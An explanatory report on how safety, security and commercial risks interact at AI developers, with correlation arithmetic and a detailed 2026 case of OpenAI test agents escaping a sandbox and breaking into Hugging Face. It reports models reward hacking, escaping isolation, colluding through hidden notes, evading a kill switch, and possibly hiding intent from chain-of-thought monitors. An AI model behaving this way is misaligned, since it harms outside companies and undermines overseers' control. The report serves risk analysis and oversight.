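# How safety, security and commercial risks interact at AI developers

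## What are safety, security and commercial risks at an AI developer?

An AI developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, trains large general-purpose AI models and sells access to them. Safety risks are that its models harm people, security risks are that intruders get into its systems, and commercial risks are that it loses the money, customers or legal permission it needs to keep going. Different staff usually handle each kind of risk, but one event can involve all three. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. By November, California had sued OpenAI, citing the incident, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

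### The three risks and who holds them

Safety risk is the chance that a model causes harm, either through misuse by its users or through its own unintended behaviour. An example of misuse came in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to infiltrate roughly 30 targets. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that a few of the intrusions succeeded. In a case of unintended behaviour, an unreleased OpenAI model was instructed to keep its test results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, according to Transformer.

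Developers try to reduce this risk with safeguards, meaning any measures that limit harm from a model. Some safeguards are built into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside it, such as classifiers (programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content), monitoring and account bans. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as a scene in a novel.

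Two groups are usually responsible for safety risk. Safety and alignment researchers test what a model can do and whether it does what its developers intend. Misuse enforcement staff watch for abusive customers and cut off their access. At OpenAI, a head of preparedness in the Safety Systems organisation develops threat models, runs capability tests and sets risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

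Security risk is the chance that a person or a model gains unauthorised access to systems, model weights or data. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A thief can use them to run a copy of the model outside the developer's monitoring and account bans, and can retrain the copy to stop refusing harmful requests.

Most security problems are more ordinary. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, carried by DT Next, reports that independent researchers found flaws that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed its code and users' chat logs. An intruder may also try to get hired. Anthropic has warned investors that someone could seek a job there under a false identity to reach proprietary information, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Information security teams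 are responsible for this risk, typically under a chief information security officer. At OpenAI, security chief Dane Stuckey and company president Greg Brockman make many of the daily decisions, employees told the reporters of the DT Next article.

Commercial risk is the chance that the developer loses revenue, funding, customers, legal standing or permission to operate. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. If growth slows, the company could run short of cash and default on financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit. The California lawsuit is also a commercial risk, because a court can impose costs or restrictions even if the product sells well. Finance teams handle cash and financing, lawyers handle lawsuits, and sales staff are responsible for keeping customers.

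### One model from training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research, when staff train and test the model in isolation; internal deployment, when employees use it for practical work; and external deployment, when people outside the company get access to it. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Each team's concerns change from stage to stage, roughly as follows, though companies divide responsibilities between teams differently.

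| Team | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment research | Dangerous capabilities, unintended goals, escapes from the test environment | Sabotage or quiet errors in research code | Behaviour that testing missed |
| Misuse enforcement | Classifiers that are not ready in time | Staff who abuse versions without safeguards | Jailbreaks, fraud and cyberattacks by customers |
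| Information security | Theft of the weights | Leaks through a model that can read messages and code | Customer data, hijacked accounts, copying of the model |
| Finance | A computing bill with no income yet | The cost of switching off a tool that staff depend on | Revenue below fixed costs |
| Legal | Rights to the training data | Damage to outsiders who never agreed to any terms | Lawsuits and regulators |
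| Sales | The launch date | Customers' questions after an incident | Refusals and access limits that send customers elsewhere |

During training, the developer does not yet know how far to trust the model. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments with few privileges, and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It also tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out.

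What safety staff find at this stage can create work for the security team and interrupt work on future products. After preliminary tests in August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached "critical" cyber capability, the top level in the company's own scheme. OpenAI tightened the protection of the model's weights, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet the new requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

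A model can access more systems when its developer uses it internally. OpenAI's employees can connect it to the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure, so the company watches for models that bypass security limits or send sensitive data to unauthorised places, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Researchers also often work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the public model's safeguards, and Transformer points out that a malicious insider could misuse one or pass its weights to a foreign government. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before internal deployment, monitoring of staff use and the security of weights.

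Developers face commercial risks at this stage even though there are no customers yet. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its Claude models write over 80% of its internal code, Transformer notes, so suspending internal use would slow the whole company. Failures at this stage can also harm people outside the developer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the Hugging Face break-in to an aeroplane on a test flight falling on people who were not passengers.

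Releasing a model gives the misuse team its full workload and the sales team a product to sell, so both have a stake in who may buy it. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, which it gave a "Critical" cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity. This ability is valuable to both defenders and attackers, and OpenAI at first offered the model only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Vetting is a safeguard against misuse, but it also limits how many customers OpenAI can sell to.

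### Where the categories blur

A jailbreak is both a safety problem and a security problem. A safety researcher sees a model giving an answer that its training should have prevented, while a security engineer sees an attacker using a specially crafted input to get past an access control, as in many software attacks. Anthropic treats jailbreaks partly as a security problem. It runs a bug bounty, the security industry's practice of paying outsiders who report flaws, and pays for jailbreaks of concern. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company has also built an automated jailbreak-finding system, which it compared with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September 2026.

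Stolen weights and jailbreaks can also lead to the same harm, even if different teams are responsible for preventing them. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that a developer make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the weights would make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe.

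A model that escapes its test environment and enters another company's servers is both a safety failure and a security breach. Yet OpenAI keeps separate response plans for AI safety incidents and cybersecurity incidents, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document explaining how it meets the new laws on frontier AI. Separate plans may make sense, since a leaked password and a deceptive model call for different experts. But somebody has to decide early, with little information, which kind of incident it is.

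Copying a model can be both a security risk and a commercial risk. CNA notes that OpenAI reports more attempts to "distill" its models, which means training a rival model on their answers. The copier may simply ask a very large number of questions through accounts that look like any other customer's, without accessing the weights or breaking into anything. Misuse staff would find the accounts, security staff would trace who runs them, and the developer would lose sales.

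### Harm to the company and harm to outsiders

The three risks differ in who gets hurt. Commercial risk by definition falls on the developer, while safety risk falls mostly on other people. Security risk can fall on either or both. For example, a leaked business plan hurts the company, leaked chat logs also hurt its users, and leaked model weights could hurt people with no connection to the company.

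Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital network, which costs the hospitals $200 million and the developer $5 million in legal fees and cancelled contracts (the figures are illustrative). A risk register that records only the company's losses would include the $5 million but leave out the $200 million, unless a court or regulator made the developer pay for it. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that most risk management techniques were developed to protect a specific person or company, whereas some of the worst harms from AI would fall on society as a whole.

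Enterprise risk management, the best-developed company-centred technique, means managing all of an organisation's risks as one portfolio instead of function by function. Staff list the threats, estimate how likely each one is and how large a loss it could cause, combine the estimates while allowing for risks that tend to occur together, and compare the total with the risk the organisation is willing to bear. Many large firms have a chief risk officer or a committee to coordinate this. Staff judge risks by their effect on the organisation's own aims. The Casualty Actuarial Society, a professional body for actuaries, defined the practice in 2003 as a way of increasing an organisation's value to its stakeholders.

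International standards make the same distinction. ISO 31000, the general risk standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and gives priority to the second definition, so it leaves out responses that do not in themselves reduce harm, such as transferring a risk to someone else. In the hospital example, insurance would repay the developer but do nothing for the patients.

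Anthropic's prospectus, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, covers all three kinds of risk. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages and range from deadly weapons to the loss of key staff, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Because the filing is for investors, it treats a catastrophe in terms of its effect on the business. Anthropic also warns that a serious incident at a different developer could bring public backlash and regulation that hurt Anthropic's own results.

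### What existing frameworks cover

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what protections it requires if it finds them. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the developer must have certain safeguards in place before release. The first frameworks appeared in late 2023. They have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's policy.

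Frontier AI frameworks deliberately cover a narrow set of risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that they suit risks with four features: AI adds to the danger beyond what existing tools allow, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be sudden or irreversible. OpenAI counts a single incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses. Developers handle lesser harms outside these frameworks. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) presents its protocols as a complement to the company's wider responsibility practices.

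Safety frameworks cover security chiefly as protection for model weights. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve included measures against misuse of deployed models, eleven included security for the weights, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. None of the nine common elements METR identified concerns revenue, funding or customers. Anthropic's policy does mention rivals, but as a reason why one company's pause might not make the world safer, not as a threat to its sales.

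This division of labour is defensible. A policy for preventing mass deaths would gain little from covering customer retention, and the Frontier Model Forum says that many developers keep broader risk policies alongside it. However, the division leaves a gap that research has not filled. Ziosi and colleagues look for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, but they consider only safety and not a developer's lost revenue. An enterprise risk manager would count the revenue, but would count harm to the public mainly to the extent that it hurt the company. Neither body of work covers how the theft of a model affects the safeguards around it, or how the loss of a customer affects next year's safety budget.

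## What does it mean for these risks to be correlated?

Risks are correlated if they occur together more often, or less often, than they would by chance. Suppose an AI developer has a serious safety incident in one year out of 20 and a serious security breach equally often (the figures here and in the examples below are illustrative). If the two were unrelated, both would happen in the same year about once in 400 years. If they instead happened in the same year once in 60 years, something would have to connect them.

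### Four kinds of link

There are four main ways in which one risk can be connected to another:

- A common cause is one underlying condition that raises several risks at once. For example, a rushed launch leaves less time to test a model for dangerous behaviour and less time to check the servers for flaws.
- In a cascade, one risk materialises and makes another more likely or more costly. For example, a model escapes from its test environment and breaks into another company's database, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.
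- Conflicting controls are measures that lower one risk and raise another. For example, a classifier that blocks questions about viruses stops some would-be attackers, but also drives away biologists who pay for the model.
- Risks can also compete for a shared resource, such as staff, computing power or time. For example, an engineer who spends March fixing a login flaw cannot spend it building a jailbreak detector.

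The remedy depends on how the risks are linked. A developer can deal with a common cause only by changing it, for example by moving the launch date. With a cascade, it can prevent the first event or stop it from spreading. Hiring more engineers eases the competition for their time, but would not by itself stop the classifier from turning biologists away.

### The safety and security typology

Engineers who work on pipelines, power plants and railways have long studied how safety and security affect each other. They usually use "safety" to mean protection from accidents and "security" to mean protection from deliberate attacks. *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS* (Li and Hankin, 2015) uses four types of relationship between the two, which it attributes to *Modeling safety and security interdependencies with BDMP* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Bouissou, 2010).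 The table applies these types to an AI developer.

| Type | Meaning | Example at an AI developer | Nearest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependence | Safety relies on security, or the reverse | Trained refusals protect nobody once a thief has the weights and retrains the copy | Cascade |
| Mutual reinforcement | A measure for one also helps the other | Logs of internal model use can expose a misbehaving model or an intruder | None, though removing a common cause has the same effect |
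| Antagonism | Requirements or measures conflict | Giving more outside testers access to a model uncovers more dangerous behaviour, but creates more accounts to hijack | Conflicting controls |
| Independence | Neither affects the other | A chatbot gives bad medical advice in the week that someone steals an office laptop | None |

The standard example of antagonism is a door. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) explains that a locked door can trap people in a fire, while an unlocked one lets in burglars. Li and Hankin describe a hypothetical pipeline whose pump and valve must both switch off when a sensor gives an abnormal reading. If an attacker jams the connections, the main shutdown fails, so safety depends on security. A backup shutdown still works until a security patch accidentally blocks it, so the patch makes the pipeline more secure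 but less safe.

Conditional dependence, as Kolb and colleagues define it, means that if the first event occurs, the second must occur too. This is stricter than a cascade, in which the first event only has to make the second more likely or more damaging.

The typology has no category for common causes or shared resources, because it covers the requirements of a technical system, not the organisation that runs it. Engineers often analyse such systems with diagrams called fault trees, which trace an accident back to combinations of smaller failures, and attack trees, which trace an attack back to combinations of smaller steps. Both methods assume that the smallest events in the diagram are statistically independent, so an analyst who forgets to include a common cause will treat its effects as unrelated.

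Research on these relationships is at an early stage. Kolb and colleagues compared 14 modelling methods and found that none had introduced new ways to represent how safety and security interact. *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025), a review of 213 publications, found far more work on how security affects safety than on the reverse, and very little on measures that help both. The shortage of work on how safety affects security is a drawback for AI developers, since a misbehaving model that causes a breach is a safety failure leading to a security failure. The engineers' definitions also do not fit AI perfectly, because AI developers mostly treat misuse of a model as a safety problem even though it is deliberate.

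### What commercial risk adds

Conflicts become much more common when commercial risk is included. A safety measure may or may not weaken security, but nearly every safety or security measure costs money, if only in salaries. But revenue pays those salaries, so a developer that loses its customers may have to cut its safety and security teams, which makes the next incident more likely.

This creates a loop. Ordinary fault trees and attack trees cannot represent loops because their chains of causes never return to the starting point. One alternative that Kolb and colleagues describe is a dynamic Bayesian network, a diagram that links events by conditional probabilities and repeats for each time period. An analyst could use one to connect this year's lost revenue to next year's chance of a breach.

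Commercial losses are also harder to trace through a system diagram. An engineer can work out what happens to a pipeline when a valve fails to close, but how much a safety incident costs an AI developer depends on how customers, judges and investors react.

### The chance of two events in the same year

For two events A and B, with yearly probabilities pA and pB, the chance that both happen in the same year is:

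P(A and B) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first term is the chance that both events would happen if they were independent. The second adds the effect of the correlation coefficient, ρ (the Greek letter rho), which is 0 if the events are independent and positive if they tend to occur together.

Suppose a safety incident and a breach each have a 5% chance of happening in a given year. If they were independent, the chance of both happening that year would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. A correlation of ρ = 0.3 adds 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95), or 1.425 percentage points. The total is about 1.7%, nearly seven times the chance under independence.

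Now suppose that each event costs the developer $100 million, and that both together cost $200 million.

| Outcome in a year | Total loss | Chance if independent | Chance at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither event | $0 | 90.25% | 91.7% |
| One event | $100 million | 9.5% | 6.65% |
| Both events | $200 million | 0.25% | 1.7% |
| Average yearly loss | | $10 million | $10 million |

The average is the same in both columns because correlation does not change how often each event happens. It only makes the events more likely to happen in the same year. The developer has more years with no incident, but also more years with two. If it has enough cash to survive a loss of $150 million, the correlation raises its yearly chance of failure from 0.25% to 1.7%.

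This holds only when the losses simply add up. Suppose two incidents in one year make customers lose faith in the company and together cost it $500 million. The average yearly loss would then be about $10.8 million if the events were independent and $15 million at ρ = 0.3.

The same correlation can have very different causes. Suppose that one year in ten is a rushed year, in which each event has a 41% chance, and that in other years each has a 1% chance. Each event still has a 5% chance overall, and both still happen together in about 1.7% of years. Here rushing makes both events more likely, but the incident does not cause the breach. Preventing the incident would therefore not change the chance of a breach, and the developer would have to stop rushing to reduce it. If safety incidents caused the breaches, preventing the incidents would also prevent those breaches.

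The coefficient also understates conflicts between rare events. If two events each have a 5% chance and never happen together, ρ is only about −0.05. A conflict between controls that kept the two from ever coinciding would therefore look like almost no correlation. The coefficient can understate positive links too. If a safety incident had a 5% chance, and a breach had a 1% chance and happened only in years with a safety incident, ρ would be just 0.44. *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management* (Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann, 1999) warns that linear correlation is a natural measure for risks that follow the bell curve or a related distribution, and that many mistakes come from assuming other risks behave the same way.

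### Why a cascade makes prevention more valuable

The chance of a cascade is easier to calculate by multiplying the chance of each step. If a safety event has a 5% chance a year, a breach follows in 40% of cases, and a commercial crisis follows in 60% of those, the chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 1.2%. Three independent events with a 5% chance each would all happen in the same year 0.0125% of the time, so the cascade is 96 times as likely.

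Suppose also that the safety event costs the developer $20 million, the breach $50 million and the commercial crisis $500 million. Each safety event then leads to an average loss of $160 million:

- $20 million from the event itself
- $20 million from the 40% chance of a breach
- $120 million from the 24% chance of a commercial crisis

Preventing the first event is therefore worth eight times that event's direct cost. This matters when teams have separate budgets. For example, a testing programme might cost $2 million a year and halve the chance of a safety event. A safety team that counted only the direct cost of safety events would expect the programme to save $0.5 million a year and might reject it. The company as a whole would expect to save $4 million a year.

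The developer could also try to stop the first event from causing others, without making that event less likely. If better isolation of test models cut the chance of a subsequent breach from 40% to 20%, the company would save $3.5 million a year. Which measure is better depends on what each one costs. These sums leave out harm to outsiders, and counting it would make prevention more valuable. They also assume that the breach and the crisis would not have happened anyway. If either might have, prevention would save less.

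### Extreme years

Correlations that developers estimate from their own records of ordinary years can understate how closely the risks are connected in extreme years. An embarrassing chatbot answer probably has no effect on security or sales, but a catastrophe could bring lawsuits, new regulation and cancelled contracts in the same month, while the security team neglected its other work to investigate it.

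Suppose safety and security problems are unrelated in most years, but once every 50 years, on average, a disaster causes severe losses from both. A developer with five years of records would have a 90% chance of never having seen such a year, in which case its data would suggest that the risks were independent.

Stock markets offer better evidence, because they produce prices every trading day. In *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, Longin and Solnik (2001) found that the correlation between national stock markets increased when markets were falling but not when they were rising. An investor who spread money across countries would have had less protection in a crash than the usual correlation suggested. Longin and Solnik caution that correlations can look higher in turbulent periods even if the underlying relationship has not changed, and that this had often made earlier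 studies misleading. To avoid the problem, they used methods designed for extreme values.

Banks and insurers have run into the same difficulty when combining different kinds of risk. The Joint Forum, a group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, interviewed financial firms in 2009, after the financial crisis. Its report, *Developments in Modelling Risk Aggregation* (2010), describes a growing consensus that linear correlation captures tail dependence, the tendency of extreme losses to occur together, poorly. Few of the people using the firms' models believed that an event with a modelled chance of 0.1% a year would happen only once in 1,000 years. Even so, the Joint Forum found no evidence that the models had contributed to any firm's failure in the crisis.

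A developer can instead ask how a severe safety, security or commercial failure would affect the other two risks. This approach is called stress testing or scenario analysis, and some firms in the Joint Forum's study were using it more. The developer has to judge what could happen, but does not have to assume that the worst year will resemble the others.

### When one developer's incident harms the rest

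Risks can also be correlated between companies. Developers use similar training methods and some of the same suppliers, and a jailbreak that works on one company's model sometimes works on another's. Developers also depend on the same regulators, investors and public opinion, so one developer's accident can hurt companies that had nothing to do with it, as Anthropic has warned its investors.

The indirect losses could be much larger than the direct ones. AIUC, a company that insures AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage. The wider economic cost could reach trillions of dollars if insurers withdrew coverage, businesses lost interest in AI and investors moved their money elsewhere, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC benefits when businesses buy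 insurance, and its figure is for a hypothetical event. But about 60% of business leaders say they have already slowed their adoption of AI because of possible errors and malfunctions, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance from the research institute GovAI.

An incident can also help a developer's rivals. Customers who blame the company may switch to a competitor, while those who blame the technology may stop buying from anyone. A moderate incident could plausibly shift sales from one developer to its rivals, and a catastrophe could reduce sales for all of them.

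Customers' losses are correlated too. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, three providers account for over 80% of deployments of the large models on which other AI products rely, so a defect at one of them could affect thousands of insured businesses at once. Insurers normally rely on most of their customers not having a claim in the same year. The developer could also face complaints and lawsuits from many customers at the same time over a single flaw.

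These links weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. A developer pays the full cost of its own precautions, but its rivals share the benefit of avoiding an industry-wide backlash. If each company counts only its own losses, it will tend to spend less on prevention than would be best for the industry, let alone the public.

### The missing loss data

The 5%, the 40% and the ρ of 0.3 are invented, because there are no loss data from which to estimate these probabilities and correlations for AI developers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) reports that there are no systematic records of insurance claims involving AI agents, so it uses scenarios to set the size of losses. It checks the scenarios against cyber insurance claims, reports on software failures and databases of AI incidents, but does not use these sources to estimate how often AI agents will cause a loss.

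Even complete records would not soon show whether these risks are correlated, because there are few leading developers and they have not existed for long. Over five years, records for five developers would contain an average of 0.4 cases of a developer having both a safety incident and a breach in the same year if the two were correlated at ρ = 0.3, compared with 0.06 if they were independent. Either way, the most likely number of cases is zero.

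Data from AI users would accumulate faster, since there are far more of them. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes that the US government build a database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's reporting system, to supply the missing figures on the frequency and size of losses. These figures would help insurers set prices but could soon be out of date. GovAI expects actuarial models, which predict future losses from past ones, to keep lagging because AI changes so quickly.

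Rough estimates may still be better than none. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI company, and that a government agency would struggle too. But it argues that even a crude price would make developers face some of the cost of a future catastrophe, a cost they now have reasons to play down. Such a price might not show a developer which precautions to take, but it could discourage the riskiest activities.

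Some conclusions also hold even if the numbers are far off. If both links in the cascade were half as strong, with a breach following 20% of safety events and a commercial crisis following 30% of those breaches, the chance of all three events would fall from 1.2% to 0.3%, which is still 24 times the chance if the events were independent.

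## How does a model's misbehaviour become a security breach and a business loss?

In July 2026, a safety failure at OpenAI led to a security breach at Hugging Face, which delayed OpenAI's research and exposed the company to a lawsuit. Nobody knows how likely such a chain of events is, but OpenAI has published enough about this one to show where its staff could have stopped it. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed intrusions by their own models.

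### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that, to measure the models' full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse hacking requests and left off the classifiers that block such requests in its products. It relied on an isolated environment to contain the models.

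This is a case of conflicting controls. Finding out what a model can do lowers safety risk later, but it raises security risk straight away because it means using few safeguards while running a model that is good at hacking.

Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale. The other, a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it to persist with long tasks and to cooperate with other agents. Both behaviours are useful in a product, but they made the incident worse.

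The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents rarely gave up on these 198 tasks, and many went looking for the answers elsewhere. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Looking up the answers was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI later found that it had unknowingly rewarded similar cheating while training the research model.

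The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the correct answers, but some kept trying to break into Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader also checked how a model had found its answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

### The chain from May to July

The dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | Event | Risk that materialised | Control that failed |
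|---|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | During training, agents leave notes for one another on a shared internal service and later reach the internet through it | Safety: models work around their restrictions | Isolation and escalation: one team notices, but the leaders of incident response do not learn what is going on |
| June 26–27 | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the service, and a security alert leads staff to the test | Security: unauthorised access inside OpenAI | The decision to stop: on-call staff advise that the test can continue |
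| July 4–7 | The agents' activity crashes the service. Security staff repair it and testing resumes | Security, plus lost research time | Diagnosis: staff fix the flaws they know about, but not the agents' behaviour |
| July 8–9 | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw, unknown until then | Safety and security together | Network isolation, with no monitor reading the agents' reasoning |
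| July 10–13 | Agents find login details that users had left exposed online, and break into Hugging Face | Security, at a company with no part in the test | Detection at OpenAI, and Hugging Face's own defences |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion. OpenAI contacts it as a customer, to ask about its own data | Commercial, for Hugging Face | Tracing: OpenAI does not yet know that its agents are responsible |
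| July 19–21 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to the agents. OpenAI tells Hugging Face and then the public | Commercial, for OpenAI | Speed: the alert comes eight days after the break-in began |

OpenAI's best chance to stop the chain of events was probably on June 27. The staff who investigated that day's alert correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were exchanging messages through the service. But the test was meant to involve hacking, so the alert may have looked like a false alarm. A week later, the leaders handling the crash still did not know how significant the messages were. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had known since late May that models under test were getting onto the internet.

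This is the difficulty with separate plans for safety and security incidents. The security staff treated the crash as a software break-in and repaired the software, but within a day of the tests restarting, agents working on unrelated tasks were cooperating again. A safety researcher might have asked why they were cooperating and whether they would still do it after the repair.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages, and 700 of them took part in the attack, according to METR's count in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Their training had some effect, as some agents found the messages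 and refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but enough others carried on for the attack to continue.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the attack, and its staff rebuilt the affected machines, hired forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. Hugging Face therefore had to pay for the consequences of OpenAI's test. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. Staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

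### What the incident cost OpenAI

OpenAI's first loss was the use of the research model. On July 20 the company blocked ExploitGym from running, and by July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it.

It also halted all work in its research clusters that let a frontier model run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then reviewed the halted projects one at a time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure.

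In late July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful work. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer and restarted on August 28, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

By then OpenAI had also restricted work on Astra, the model it had said on August 7 might have "critical" hacking ability. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then confirmed the rating on September 1. It planned to give only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities at first. It also warned ordinary customers that the new safety checks might slow or stop their legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI later held back another version, GPT-6.1 Astra, while it worked to meet its safety standards.

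The pauses ended, but OpenAI must keep paying for its new monitoring system. Small classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI reviewers. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between projects.

The 20% applies only to the computing that the developer monitors. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on computing and monitors half of it (the figures are illustrative). Monitoring would add $100 million, or 10%, to its computing bill. The developer could instead spend that money on training a better model or serving more customers, so efforts to reduce the three risks compete for the same computing power.

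On September 20, a model working on an information-search task got around its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI again stopped training and testing its most capable models (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026). Kahn took the escape as a sign that the repairs announced in August had not been enough. The company's "kill switch" also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

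The chatbot incident did less harm than the one in July, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running. But OpenAI decided to begin a new training run rather than restart the affected one, according to the Chinese news site Qianlong. The company therefore lost the time it had spent on the old run and at least some of the computing.

During a pause in training that ended on October 1, OpenAI used a vast amount of computing to have AI agents attack its research systems, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The agents found flaws in almost every service that used the few outside connections OpenAI had kept for purposes such as logging.

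OpenAI then removed live internet access from the training of its frontier models. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* notes that internet access helps teach models to browse, so removing it could make OpenAI's products worse at a task customers pay for. OpenAI has said it will keep the restriction until its safeguards improve.

### Would the new monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. It used them on many training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the break-in.

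In October, OpenAI replayed the recorded incident with its expanded monitoring system switched on. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to step in.

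That is plausible, but the replay was a fairly easy test. Diario TI, a technology news site, points out that OpenAI ran it itself and that nobody has published an independent check. OpenAI had also used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the replay shows that they can recognise an attack OpenAI has already studied, but not whether they would catch a new one.

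Staff also have to act on alerts. OpenAI received one on June 27, two weeks before the break-in, and let the test continue. A new rule may therefore matter as much as the new monitors. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the June alert, staff would probably have had to pause the test, because the alert was correct.

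The September escape is better evidence, because it was new and happened during real training. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The response was far faster than in July, but the model had already reached the internet, so developers still need isolation to prevent escapes, even if monitoring can shorten them.

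The agents in July were also easier to monitor because they wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI acknowledges that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its written reasoning.

### Intrusions by other developers' models

By August 19, every major AI developer had reported a recent cyber incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). These incidents also began when models went beyond what their testers intended, but the security failures were different.

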